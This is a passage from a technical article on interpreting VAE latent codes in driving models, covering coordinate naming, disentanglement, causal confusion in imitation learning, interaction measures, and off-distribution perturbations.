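Counting regions gives "trees", because the marked pixels there are scattered in small specks. Counting pixels gives "road", but road covers so much of the picture that it would have about 620 marked pixels if the tool picked them at random. The last column corrects for this and gives "vehicles", which have almost eight times as many marked pixels as expected by chance. Neither published rule includes this correction, so both favor common classes.

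Even a correct label shows only where the image changed. "Road" could mean that the road bends more, is wet or has a shadow across it, and these call for very different steering. Bairouk and colleagues show example images in which coordinates appear sensitive to road edges or vehicle outlines. They don't report how often the labels are right, or how often a coordinate gets the same label on different images.

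### What the decoder draws and what the controller uses

Better counting would not solve a more basic problem. A coordinate's name comes from the decoder's picture, but its effect on steering comes from the controller, which can use the same code differently.

The decoder learns to reduce pixel error, which favours large surfaces. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a traffic light covers 3 × 3 pixels. If the decoder draws it green instead of red, and the red and green channels are each wrong by 0.8, the squared error is

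9 × 2 × 0.8² ≈ 11.5.

If the decoder draws the road slightly too bright, by 0.05 in all three channels over 40% of the picture, the squared error is

6,240 × 3 × 0.05² ≈ 46.8.

The barely visible error in brightness adds four times as much to the loss as getting the traffic light completely wrong. With only 32 coordinates available, recording the shade of the road therefore reduces the loss more than recording the traffic light.

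Amini and colleagues' uncertainty maps fit this account. They drew many codes from the encoder's distribution for an image, decoded them all and marked the pixels that varied most. These pixels lay around adjacent vehicles, the distant horizon and snow beside the road. They explain that 25 coordinates cannot encode these "less meaningful details". But a nearby vehicle matters to a driver, and vehicles and weather are among the things the coordinates supposedly represent.

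Small objects can matter a lot for control. *DriveZero* (2026) reports that a driving policy scored better in all six test settings when its input included the state of the traffic lights. (The running example only steers, so traffic lights probably matter less to it than to a model that also brakes.) A reconstruction that looks close to the original is therefore weak evidence that the code contains what driving requires, although *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2019) concludes from its reconstructions that its code does.

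The opposite can happen too, with the code recording something that the decoder hardly draws. In the running example, the steering error also trains the encoder, so a small detail can earn a place in the code by improving the steering. Suppose sunlight on the road raises coordinates 7 and 12 by 1 each, while a distant cyclist raises only coordinate 7, by 0.3. The controller computes

command = −0.01 × (z₇ − z₁₂).

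Sunlight raises both coordinates equally and has no effect on the steering. The cyclist changes the command by −0.003, slightly to the left. An investigator raises coordinate 7 by 0.3, and the command also changes by −0.003. Because the cyclist is only a few pixels wide, the only visible change in the decoded picture is a brighter road. The investigator names the coordinate "sunlight" and wrongly reports that the network steers left in bright sun.

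In experiments by Roshdi and colleagues, a decoder and a recurrent network treated the same code differently. The recurrent network predicts the next code from the current one. When the researchers raised one group of coordinates by 2 or 3, the decoder drew a car, but the recurrent network predicted a next frame with a cyclist in its place. A relevance analysis suggested that the recurrent network was responding to the raised coordinates even before the car became visible. However, this network is a predictor rather than a controller, and the VAE was poor, losing the car and the crosswalk when it reconstructed a street scene. The experiments show that the mismatch can occur, but not how common it is.

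Some designs give small objects more weight. *Increasing the Efficiency of Policy Learning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) uses a bird's-eye view with separate input channels for green, yellow and red lights. *NTR* (2026) trains a planner to reconstruct only selected patches of the camera images, and measures the error in another network's features instead of pixels. For an existing model, an investigator can freeze the encoder and train a small network, called a probe, to predict the colour of the traffic light from the code. If the probe succeeds, the code contains the colour, even if the decoder never reproduces it. The probe can't show whether the controller uses the colour.

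### Measuring instead of looking

A coordinate's name is easier to check when it refers to something measurable. Mammen and colleagues, working with a VAE for highway manoeuvres, calculated 12 physical quantities for every manoeuvre, including the starting speed, the final position across the road and the duration of the lane change. For each coordinate, they measured how much of the variation in each quantity a straight-line fit explained across the recorded manoeuvres. They also swept the coordinate, decoded each changed code, recalculated the quantities and correlated them with the size of the change.

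The results for three coordinates that training had not tied to any label were:

| Coordinate | Quantity | Variation explained by the coordinate | Variation explained by the best PCA component | Correlation in the sweep | Change for a step of 0.2, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Starting speed | 76% | 71% | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| 9 | Final position across the road | 64% | 52% | 0.80 | 0.11 |
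| 4 | Change in speed | 50% | 77% | 0.71 | 0.14 |

Coordinate 5 explains the final speed about as well as it explains the starting speed, so "speed" is a reasonable name for it. Both the encoder and the decoder support this name, because the encoder gives faster manoeuvres different values of the coordinate and the decoder turns those values back into faster manoeuvres.

The table needs both the correlation and the change per step, because a coordinate that raised the speed by 0.001 metres per second per unit, in a perfectly straight line, would have a correlation of 1 but no practical importance. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard linear method that finds the directions in which the data vary most, does nearly as well as the VAE on starting speed and much better on change in speed. The VAE may therefore have isolated speed simply because speed varies so much in these recordings.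 This doesn't make the name wrong, but it is a reason not to credit the model with special understanding of driving.

Other quantities did not correspond to any single coordinate. No coordinate explained more than 6% of the variation in the duration of any phase of the manoeuvre, but a small neural network given all ten coordinates explained between 46% and 66%. The code therefore contains timing information that naming individual coordinates would miss. Accelerations also matched single coordinates poorly, perhaps partly because of how Mammen and colleagues calculated them. They assumed constant acceleration within each phase, which reproduces only about a fifth of the variation in the recorded speeds.

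Applying this to a camera model requires measurements of the scene, such as the distance to the nearest parked vehicle from a laser scanner or the curvature of the road from a map. The investigator can correlate these with the encoder's mean values on real images, without using the decoder. *Pic2Spec* (2026) does something similar for microscope images of cells, where the decoder produces a light spectrum instead of a picture. It finds the coordinates that strongly affect the spectrum, then compares the area, shape, brightness and sharpness of cells with low and high values of those coordinates. Naming sparse features by the images that activate them most strongly also relies on the model's inputs. If a control model also receives speed or route data, a coordinate may follow those instead of the image. To separate these influences in their planner, Gagvani and colleagues kept each of 9,000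 images fixed while changing the intended route and the car's recent motion.

Measuring what a coordinate represents also gives the steering effect a useful unit. In the earlier invented example, raising coordinate 7 by one unit changed the command by −0.010. If the same unit corresponds to a van being 2 metres closer, the effect is −0.005 per metre closer. The scale of the coordinate cancels out, so this figure doesn't depend on whether the investigator used posterior spreads, population spreads or a fixed step, provided that the command and the van's distance both change linearly with the coordinate. The figure also assumes that coordinate 7 represents only the van.

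### Tests for a name

A coordinate's name should hold on images that weren't used to choose it. *PCA-VAE* (2026) calls the coordinates of a face model semantic after varying five of them on one held-out face, which doesn't show whether they have the same effect on other faces. For a driving model, the investigator could write down a prediction such as "raising coordinate 7 brings the van closer", run the sweep on several hundred new images and report how often the prediction is right. The images should include bends, straight roads, rain and darkness. Some should have no van, because if the coordinate changes something else in those scenes, it needs a broader name. It also helps to check whether the prediction is right as often for any of the other 31 coordinates.

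Retraining is a harder test, because changing a network's random seed can change what the coordinates mean. The seed determines the starting weights and other random choices during training. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) compared six VAE variants designed to give each factor its own coordinate. The seed and the training settings affected the result more than the choice of variant did. In *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026), different seeds again led to markedly different patterns of encoding.

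A coordinate with the same index can have a different meaning after the model is retrained, because the order and signs of the coordinates are arbitrary. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) therefore allows for reordering and reversed signs when comparing models trained with different seeds. It assumes that models that separate the factors well will learn similar codes, while models that mix the factors will each mix them differently.

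An investigator can apply the same idea to a single name by encoding the same images with both models and correlating the coordinates. If coordinate 7 of the first model has a correlation of −0.95 with coordinate 19 of the second and almost none with the others, the name carries over with its direction reversed. If it instead has correlations of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50 with three coordinates that are uncorrelated with each other, those three together explain

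0.60² + 0.55² + 0.50² ≈ 0.91

of its variation. The second model has kept nearly all the information, but no longer in one coordinate. Bairouk and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the ten parts of their cross-validation, so they could have made this comparison without any further training. They don't report one, which leaves open whether the coordinate 2 that stood out in their results has a counterpart in the other nine models.

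A name that fails the retraining test can still be accurate for the network driving the car, but investigators would have to establish it again after every software update that retrains the encoder.

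## Whether coordinates can be moved one at a time

The explanation "the car steered left because coordinate 7 went up" treats coordinate 7 as something that can change while the other 31 stay put. It is tempting to justify this by calling the coordinates independent, but that word covers three different assumptions:

- Statistical independence: across real images, the value of one coordinate gives no information about the value of another.
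- Disentanglement: each coordinate follows one factor of the scene, such as the bend of the road, and no other.
- Additivity: moving two coordinates together changes the command by the sum of their separate effects.

Any of these can fail while the other two hold, and each failure undermines a different conclusion.

### Three small examples

Suppose coordinate z₁ tracks the bend of the road, z₂ tracks the closeness of a parked van, and the command is 3z₁ + z₂. Both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because the vans in the recordings are mostly parked on bends. Moving one coordinate at a time still gives the correct slopes, 3 and 1, even though the coordinates are not independent. Fitting a straight line to the recorded commands against z₂ alone would misleadingly give a slope of 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4, because the line also picks up the effect of the bend.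 Perturbation separates the two effects, but raising one coordinate alone may produce a code that real images rarely produce.

Disentanglement can fail even when the coordinates are statistically independent and their effects add up. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent with standard normal distributions, and let the command be

4(z₁ + z₂)/√2.

The command has a slope of 4/√2, or about 2.83, along each coordinate. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new coordinates u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2. The command becomes 4u₁, so its slope is 4 along u₁ and 0 along u₂. The new coordinates are also independent and standard normal. If the decoder and the controller undo the rotation in their first layers, every picture and every command stays the same.

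Suppose u₁ is the bend of the road and u₂ is the brightness of the scene. An investigator who varies the u coordinates finds that brightness has no effect on the steering. Another who varies the z coordinates finds that the two are equally important, and that changing either one changes both the bend and the brightness. Both results are correct, but only the first investigator can tell whether brightness affected the steering.

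Additivity fails if, for example, the command is z₁ × z₂, where z₁ describes the size of an obstacle and z₂ describes which side of the lane it is on. When both are 0, moving either one alone does nothing, so both impact scores are 0, but moving both by 1 changes the command by 1. Averaging over many images helps somewhat. If both coordinates are standard normal, raising z₁ by 1 changes the command by 0.8 in absolute terms on average, which is the average absolute value of z₂. But the average can't show that each coordinate matters only in combination with the other.

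### Why images alone do not fix the axes

The problem in the rotation example also arises for factors that aren't normally distributed. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any two or more independent factors z with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, even though every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z. One such function stretches each factor until it is normally distributed, rotates the result, and reverses the stretching.

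A generator that starts from f(z) and undoes f can produce the same images, equally often, as one that starts from z. An algorithm given only the images can't determine which set of factors is the real one, and a code that separates one set must mix the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even an unlimited number of images would not remove the ambiguity, but that real data and particular networks may have structure that favours the right solution.

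A VAE does favour certain axes, because its encoder adds separate noise to each coordinate. Suppose that noise with variance σ² adds 99σ²/2 to the reconstruction error if it affects the bend and 3σ²/2 if it affects the brightness, and that reconstruction and the KL term have equal weight. With one factor per coordinate, the loss is smallest when the posterior spreads are 0.1 and 0.5. After a turn of 45 degrees, noise in either coordinate affects both factors, and the best spread is 0.14 for both. The smallest possible loss is then higher by

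ln(52/20) ≈ 0.96.

For the two original spreads, 1/σ² is 100 and 4, so 52 is the arithmetic mean of these values and 20 is the geometric mean. Training favours the separated code because the two means differ. If both factors affected the picture equally, the means would be equal and the loss would not favour either set of axes.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, tested how much this preference matters. They replaced the separate noise with a more flexible distribution that has no preferred axes, and kept the rest of the VAE the same. They measured disentanglement with a score that reaches 1 when each coordinate helps to predict only one factor. This score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on images of coloured 3D shapes and from 0.19 to 0.10 on images of flat shapes. The separate noise clearly helps, but even with it, the score on the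 flat shapes was low for such simple pictures.

The random seed also has a large influence on disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE variants, six strengths of regularisation, 50 seeds and seven sets of simple images. The variant explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average, the variant and the strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest.

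Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to pick a good model from several trained ones without labels. Neither the reconstruction error nor the KL term was consistently related to disentanglement. Settings that worked well on one data set did at least as well as a random choice in 59.3% of trials on another, using the same measure for both. None of the data sets contained street scenes, so this figure may not apply to driving, but nothing suggests that complicated scenes would be easier.

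The same study found that stronger regularisation generally made the sampled codes, which include the encoder's noise, less correlated, while the mean values became more correlated. Noise can hide a correlation between the means. If two coordinates each have a posterior spread of 0.9 and a population spread of 0.44, like coordinate B in the earlier example, and their means have a correlation of 0.8, their sampled values have a correlation of only about 0.15, because four fifths of the variance is noise. An investigator who perturbs the mean values should therefore check the correlations of those values.

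### Factors that occur together

If vans mostly stand on bends, a code with one coordinate for vans and one for bends will have correlated coordinates, but a VAE's prior favours independent ones. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves that, under certain smoothness conditions, a model with an independent prior can match the distribution of such images perfectly only if its code mixes the factors. With a separate coordinate for each factor, the model would generate rare combinations, such as vans on straight roads, too often.

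A small calculation shows what the mixed code does to an explanation. Let b be the bend and v the closeness of the van, each with a spread of 1, and let their correlation be 0.8. The coordinates

z₁ = (b + v)/√3.6 and z₂ = (b − v)/√0.4

are uncorrelated and have a spread of 1, so they suit the prior. Now suppose the controller responds only to the bend, with the command 4b. In terms of the code, the command is

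3.79z₁ + 1.26z₂.

Raising z₁ sharpens the bend and brings the van closer. If an investigator names this coordinate "van", the slope of 3.79 suggests that vans strongly affect the steering, when they have no effect on it. Correlating the coordinate with measurements of the scene doesn't help, because z₁ has a correlation of 0.95 with both the bend and the van.

Träuble and colleagues observed this pattern in trained models. In one experiment, object size was strongly correlated with viewing angle. One coordinate often followed the two factors as they rose together, while another followed the remaining difference between them. They also scored how hard each pair of factors was to separate in the code. The correlated pair scored 0.38 on average, compared with 0.09 for a typical other pair. Without the correlation, the same pair scored 0.08. The effect was much weaker on two other data sets,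 where the correlated pair scored 0.17 against 0.13 and 0.20 against 0.16. A correlation in the driving data is therefore a good reason to suspect mixing, but a particular model may not have mixed the factors badly.

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that labels don't resolve the conflict between independence and disentanglement, because no code can put correlated factors into independent parts even when every factor has a label. It proposes the weaker goal of conditional independence, which allows the part of the code for the van to be correlated with the bend, but only as much as real vans are correlated with bends.

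### When factors can be recovered

Researchers have recently looked for other assumptions that make the factors recoverable from images. Simon and colleagues require the pixel changes caused by one factor to be orthogonal to those caused by another at every setting of the factors, so that multiplying the two changes pixel by pixel and adding up the products gives 0. With some further technical conditions, this is enough to recover independent factors if at most one is normally distributed. They also prove a version for statistically dependent factors, provided that each has a limited range and every combination of values can occur. Both results are consistent with the theorem by Locatello and colleagues, which applies when nothing restricts how the factors produce the images.

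Both versions are hard to satisfy with driving images. In an example from Simon and colleagues, altitude and temperature meet the requirement about combinations because a heated room can exist on a high mountain. But the colour of a traffic light is undefined when there is no traffic light, as is the distance to a parked van on an empty road. Orthogonality is also doubtful for many pairs. When the sun comes out, the road gets brighter, and when a pale van comes closer, it covers part of the road with brighter pixels, so both changes brighten some of the same pixels.

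Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, study which pixels each factor affects, without requiring the factors to be statistically independent. Their simplest condition is that no two factors affect the same pixel. Another allows overlaps, as with shadows or partly hidden objects, as long as neither factor's pixels include all of the other's. Two parked cars could satisfy this even if one partly hides the other. Weather and a van probably could not, because weather changes almost every pixel, including all those the van affects.

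Another option is to use recordings from several known settings, such as different cities. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) allows factors to be related across the whole data set if they are independent within each setting and their distributions differ enough between settings. The theorem requires 2N + 1 settings for N factors, so recovering 32 factors would take 65 settings. A company with a large fleet of cars could record that many, but five hours of recordings would leave less than five minutes for each setting.

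### The driving VAE of 2024

Bairouk and colleagues report no measure of disentanglement for their 32 coordinates. Their loss gives little reason to assume the coordinates are disentangled, because reconstruction has 100 times the weight of the KL term. How strongly this favours reconstruction depends on the scale of the pixels, which the paper doesn't give. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, every squared error is 255² = 65,025 times larger, and the same weights favour reconstruction by that much more.

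Even on the smaller scale, the KL term has little influence. Raising it by 2 still lowers the total loss if the summed squared error falls by more than 0.02, and drawing the traffic light in the wrong colour in the earlier example added 11.5 to that error. The preference for separated axes is also tiny. In the example with the bend and the brightness, separating the factors lowered the loss by 0.96, which becomes about 0.001 when multiplied by the KL term's weight of 0.001. Lowering the steering error by 0.015 would achieve the same reduction, and that error averaged 0.73 on the training data. So if mixing two factors made the steering slightly more accurate, training could easily favour the mixture.

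The steering term might still help in one way, because it favours a latent code in which the direction the controller uses most has its own coordinate. However, this coordinate would follow whatever changes the steering, which could be a combination of bends, vans and road edges.

Measuring disentanglement would require labels for some factors, and the scores can be misleading. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested common measures on artificial codes with known properties. One measure pairs each factor with a coordinate and averages the correlations. When the factors were strongly correlated, it gave scores of up to 0.97 to codes that mixed them. Another measure, based on how useful each coordinate is for predicting each factor, gave a perfect score to a code that had lost nine of ten factors.

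With many coordinates and few labels, a coordinate can also match a label by chance. According to Joshi and colleagues, the correlation-based score of a random code scales roughly as √(2 ln m / n) for m coordinates and n images. With 32 coordinates, this is about 0.37 for 50 labelled images and 0.08 for 1,000. A correlation of 0.4 between some coordinate and the distance to a van would therefore mean little if only 50 images had labels.

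### Policies that rely on the wrong factor

Suppose the code is perfectly disentangled, and perturbation shows that a driving model brakes when one coordinate rises. Suppose also that the coordinate follows a dashboard brake light, an example from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which studies models that learn by copying an expert. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings because braking always switches it on. A model that relies on the light instead of on pedestrians can score well on recorded data and then fail to brake on the road.

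More input can therefore make a model worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V that compared two models, identical except that one also received the car's past positions. That model predicted held-out recordings better, but when it drove, it covered only about half the distance the other did (145 versus 269) and had almost twice as many collisions (6.5 versus 3.4).

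To study the problem under controlled conditions, de Haan and colleagues drew the previous action as a digit on the screen of three Atari games, Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. A VAE compressed each screen into 30 coordinates, or 50 for UpNDown. The researchers then looked for the coordinates that the policy (the model that chooses the actions) should use:

1. Train one policy on the expert's actions while randomly setting some coordinates to 0. The policy also receives the mask, a list of which coordinates are switched on.
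2. Choose a mask, let the policy play a whole game with it, and record the reward.
3. Fit a straight-line model that predicts the reward from the mask.
4. Choose the next mask at random, favouring coordinates that seem to raise the reward, and repeat.

With 30 coordinates there are about a billion possible masks, too many to try. The straight-line model makes the search feasible by assuming that the coordinates' contributions to the reward add up, which is the same additivity assumption made earlier about the command.

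The search improved the reward in all three games. In Pong and UpNDown, the policy did as well as one trained on a VAE code of the screens without the digit. To check the mask chosen in Pong, de Haan and colleagues replaced the switched-off coordinates with random values and decoded the result. The ball and paddles stayed the same while the digit changed or became unreadable. With a random mask of the same size, the ball and paddles changed too.

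In two simpler control tasks without images, the researchers knew the true causes, and the search found them. One task was to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward. The search needed tens of trial runs on this task, while a competing imitation method needed about 1,500 to reach a similar reward.

De Haan and colleagues also tested whether the search needs a disentangled code. They took a three-input task, driving a car out of a valley, and rotated the inputs so that each one mixed all three. After 30 trial runs, the average reward was −145 with mixed inputs and −137 with separate ones. When the search instead used 20 queries to the expert, the rewards were −165 with mixed inputs and −140 with separate ones. Mixing made the search less effective because switching off a mixed input removes useful information along with the misleading part.

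Images make this harder. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) compared the mask search with its own method on six Atari games with the same kind of problem. The mask search did worse on most of the games, even after 100 episodes of trial and error. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of learning disentangled codes from images. The evidence is indirect because the comparison didn't vary disentanglement separately, but the explanation fits the results with rotated inputs.

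Perturbation would show that the braking model relies on the dashboard light, but not that this is a mistake. A model that brakes for pedestrians could have an identical impact score for its pedestrian coordinate. De Haan and colleagues used rewards or the expert to identify such mistakes. In the car-and-valley task, they also tried using the recordings alone. Once the previous state and action were known, the two true causes and the planted cue all gave almost no further information about the expert's action, so they couldn't distinguish the causes from the cue statistically.

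The extra information can also come from choosing how each trial begins. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the starting state and use the outcome to decide which coordinates to remove, without asking the expert questions or using rewards. Under their assumptions, the method never removes a true cause, although it may leave some misleading coordinates in place. They tested it on balancing a pole and moving a simulated arm, which are both much easier to restart in a chosen state than a car in traffic.

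### Moving several coordinates at once

The most direct remedy for a failure of additivity is to move coordinates in pairs. For coordinates i and j, the interaction is

c(z + δeᵢ + δeⱼ) − c(z + δeᵢ) − c(z + δeⱼ) + c(z).

The effect of moving two coordinates together, minus the sum of their separate effects, is 0 when the two effects add up. For the product z₁ × z₂ at the origin, this difference is 1 when δ = 1, so it detects the effect that single perturbations miss. A code with 32 coordinates has 496 pairs, and testing each pair with one step takes 529 runs of the controller per image, including the single moves and the unchanged code. That is manageable for a controller with 19 neurons. Testing pairs would still miss effects that need three coordinates to move together, and there are 4,960 sets of three.

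Sobol indices summarise interactions among any number of coordinates. They measure how much of the variance in the command comes from each coordinate when all the coordinates vary independently. A coordinate's first-order index is the share of the variance it explains by itself, averaged over the values of the others. Its total index also includes every interaction involving that coordinate. If the total index is much larger than the first-order index, the coordinate matters mainly in combination with others. A standard way to estimate both indices uses N × (d + 2) runs, where N is the number of base samples and d is the number of coordinates, so 1,000 base samples and 32 coordinates require 34,000 runs.

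Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the difference between two commands among the coordinates. The investigator picks a baseline code and changes it into the code of the actual image one coordinate at a time, recording how much the command changes at each step. A coordinate's Shapley value is the average change it produces over all possible orders. These values always add up to the full difference, which is useful to a passenger who wants to know how much of a left turn came from the van. An exact calculation for 32 coordinates needs up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, codes, so investigators usually sample some of the orders. A thousand random orders take about 31,000 runs.

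For the earlier examples, with standard normal coordinates, the measures give these results:

| Measure | Command 4(z₁ + z₂)/√2 | Same model after turning the axes | Command z₁ × z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes at the origin | 2.83 and 2.83 | 4 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| First-order Sobol indices | 50% and 50% | 100% and 0% | 0% and 0% |
| Total Sobol indices | 50% and 50% | 100% and 0% | 100% and 100% |
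| Shapley values from z = (0, 0) to z = (1, 1) | 2.83 and 2.83 | 5.66 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The last column shows that total indices and Shapley values reflect the interaction. The other two columns show that none of these measures corrects for entangled coordinates, because all of them change when the axes rotate. The length of the vector of slopes stays the same, since √(2.83² + 2.83²) = 4. It measures how sensitive the steering is to the code as a whole, but not how much of that sensitivity comes from the bend or the brightness.

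Shapley values also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), z₂ gets all the credit in the product example, because z₁ doesn't change. An explanation therefore has to include its baseline, such as the same street without a van or an average street.

The choice of Shapley value also matters when coordinates are correlated. Suppose the command is 3z₁, so the controller ignores z₂, and the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.8. A version of the Shapley value that sets coordinates directly gives z₂ no credit. Another version divides up the command's variance according to how well each set of coordinates predicts the command. It gives z₂ 32% of the credit, because z₂ helps to predict z₁. This second version is useful for predicting the command but misleading about what the controller uses. Setting coordinates directly avoids this problem but may test combinations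 that don't occur in real images.

Labels for some of the factors can reduce entanglement directly. Träuble and colleagues used a small number of labels to learn a linear function that converts two mixed coordinates into the two correlated factors. With 100 labels, the entanglement score of the most strongly correlated pair fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and with 10,000 labels it fell only slightly further, to 0.15.

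For the vans and bends, such a formula would tell the investigator how to change one factor but not the other. To bring the van closer by one unit without changing the bend, the investigator raises z₁ by 0.53 and lowers z₂ by 1.58. The effects on the command are +2 and −2, which cancel, so the investigator correctly concludes that the van has no influence. This method also perturbs two coordinates, but the labels determine the direction.

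The correction works less well when more than two coordinates share the correlated factors, or when a factor consists of categories with no natural order, such as types of vehicle. Träuble and colleagues found that a small neural network can help in those cases. They also trained VAEs on pairs of images that differ in only one factor, without labels for which one. This often produced perfect disentanglement scores, even when the factors were strongly correlated. Such pairs are easy to make in a simulator, but consecutive frames from a moving car differ in many factors. Training on pairs also produces a new encoder, so the investigator would be explaining a different model from the one that was driving. The correction with 100 labels leaves the original model unchanged.

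## Whether the changed code still resembles real data

Setting one coordinate by hand shows how the controller responds to it, but the resulting code may be one that no camera image would produce. The controller still outputs a command, because it accepts any 32 numbers. Training used only codes from recorded images, so the command for an off-distribution code depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

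### How a modest step leaves the data

Suppose z₁ and z₂ each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. An investigator starts from the average code, (0, 0), and raises z₁ by 2 without changing z₂. Neither value is unusual by itself. About one image in 22 has a z₁ at least that far from the average, and 0 is the most common value of z₂. But the combination is very rare, because z₂ is usually close to 1.8 when z₁ is 2.

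The Mahalanobis distance captures this. It measures how far a code lies from the mean in units of the data's own spread, taking correlations into account. For two coordinates with unit spread and correlation ρ, its square is

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

At (2, 0), the squared distance is 4/0.19, or about 21.1, so the distance is about 4.6. If z₂ also changes, to 1.8, the squared distance is (4 − 6.48 + 3.24)/0.19 = 4, so the distance is 2. If the codes are normally distributed, about one real code in 7 lies at a distance of 2 or more, but only about one in 37,000 lies at 4.6 or more.

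Much shorter steps can have the same result if they are large compared with the coordinate's conditional spread, which is how much it varies among images that agree on all the other coordinates. In this example the conditional spread is √0.19, or about 0.44, less than half the population spread. In a code with 32 coordinates, the other 31 may predict the remaining one much more precisely. If they explain 99% of its variance, the conditional spread is 0.1, and the fixed step of 0.3 that Makiyeh and colleagues used is three times as large.

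The 2024 tool changes codes in steps of two posterior spreads, which is safer in this respect because the decoder and the controller are trained with noise of about that size. But these steps show little about how the car would respond to a different street. Bairouk and colleagues report no comparison between their changed codes and real ones.

Far from the data, a controller's output can be almost arbitrary. Imagine one controller that computes the command 3z₁ and another that computes

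3z₁ + 10 × max(0, |z₁ − z₂| − 1.5).

The extra term is zero unless the coordinates differ by more than 1.5, which happens in fewer than one real image in a thousand, so the two controllers are almost impossible to tell apart on recorded drives. But at (2, 0), one outputs 6 and the other 11, so an investigator who tested that point would report very different effects for them.

### Gaps that the prior leaves

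Using a VAE does not guarantee that this problem is avoided, because its KL term compares the prior with the distribution of codes for each image separately, never with the combined distribution for all images. The term does pull the codes towards the prior, a standard normal distribution with no gaps or correlations, and Bairouk and colleagues credit it with giving the latent space more structure.

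The KL term therefore doesn't measure correlations between coordinates across images. It is a sum over single coordinates, so shuffling the values of z₂ among the images would leave its average unchanged, even if the correlation with z₁ fell from 0.9 to 0. Training indirectly discourages strong correlations, because two correlated coordinates record much of the same information twice, but the KL term doesn't rule them out.

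The codes can also leave gaps where the prior density is high. Suppose a coordinate records only whether a van is in view. Half the images contain a van and have a mean of 0.995, the other half have a mean of −0.995, and the posterior spread is always 0.1. Across all the images, the codes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, just like the prior. Yet the prior's most likely value, 0, is almost ten posterior spreads away from both groups. A step of one population spread from either group toward the other ends almost exactly at 0. The decoder may draw half a van or a grey smear there, and the network's training on the two real cases doesn't determine what command it outputs for such an image. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't detect the problem, because 0 is the mean and so has a distance of 0.

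The starting point can also lie in a gap. Mammen and colleagues varied the coordinates of their highway VAE, starting from the average code of the training data, which covers six types of manoeuvre, including left and right lane changes. Training gave each type its own centre along one coordinate, so the average probably falls between types. The researchers intended the space between types to produce transitional manoeuvres, but the average of a left and a right lane change needn't resemble anything a driver does. Starting from the code of a recorded example avoids this problem.

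### Holding the other coordinates fixed or letting them follow

An investigator can keep the changed code close to real codes by adjusting the other coordinates to match the perturbed one, for example by raising z₂ to 1.8 whenever z₁ rises to 2. Like the Shapley values based on prediction, this conditional perturbation can give credit to a coordinate that the controller does not use. If the command is 3z₂, this perturbation of z₁ changes the command by 5.4, although only the change in z₂ affects it.

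To find out whether the van caused the left turn, the investigator should hold the other coordinates fixed. But streets with vans differ from other streets in more than the van, so an investigator who wants to predict how the car will behave on them should let the other coordinates change along with the van's.

Statisticians have debated a similar choice for models with named inputs, such as age or income. Permutation importance, a popular measure, shuffles one input's values among the examples, leaves the other inputs alone and records how much worse the predictions become. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, object that shuffling creates combinations absent from the training data. For example, shuffling pregnancy status in data that also records sex would produce pregnant men. Their objection also applies to curves that trace a model's prediction for one example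 as a single input changes. Sweeping a latent coordinate produces the same kind of curve.

In a simulation, Hooker and Mentch computed an output as a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. Inputs 1 to 5 had a weight of 1, and input 9 had a weight of 1.2. They trained random forests, which average many decision trees, and small neural networks on 2,000 examples, and repeated this 50 times. When all the inputs were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly. When inputs 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling ranked these two above inputs 3 to 5, and often above input 9, for both kinds of model, even though the true weights had not changed. Shuffling still gave the right order for a linear model, which extrapolates correctly when the true relationship is linear.

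A smaller simulation shows the cause. The output depended only on input 1, but input 2 was correlated with input 1. Where there were data points, the forest's predictions depended mainly on input 1. Away from the data, they depended on both inputs, because each tree reused a prediction from some distant part of the data. Shuffling input 2 moved many points into those empty regions, so input 2 appeared to matter.

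Such tests are defensible when the question is about the model itself. The forest does respond to input 2 in the empty regions, so a high score describes the forest correctly. The score is wrong only about the formula that generated the data, which is the standard Hooker and Mentch use. An explanation of a steering network is about the network, so part of their objection doesn't apply. But a response that occurs only at codes the camera never produces can't have contributed to any turn the car has made. It matters mainly to an engineer who worries that a damaged camera might produce such a code.

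Hooker and Mentch recommend removing the input and retraining, shuffling it conditionally on the other inputs, or distilling the model into one that is easier to inspect. Retraining shows whether the task requires an input, but it produces a different controller from the one in the car. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, also blame extrapolation and propose three replacements. One uses a restricted form of accumulated local effects, a technique that suits latent codes well. This technique covers a long distance in many short steps, each starting from real data.

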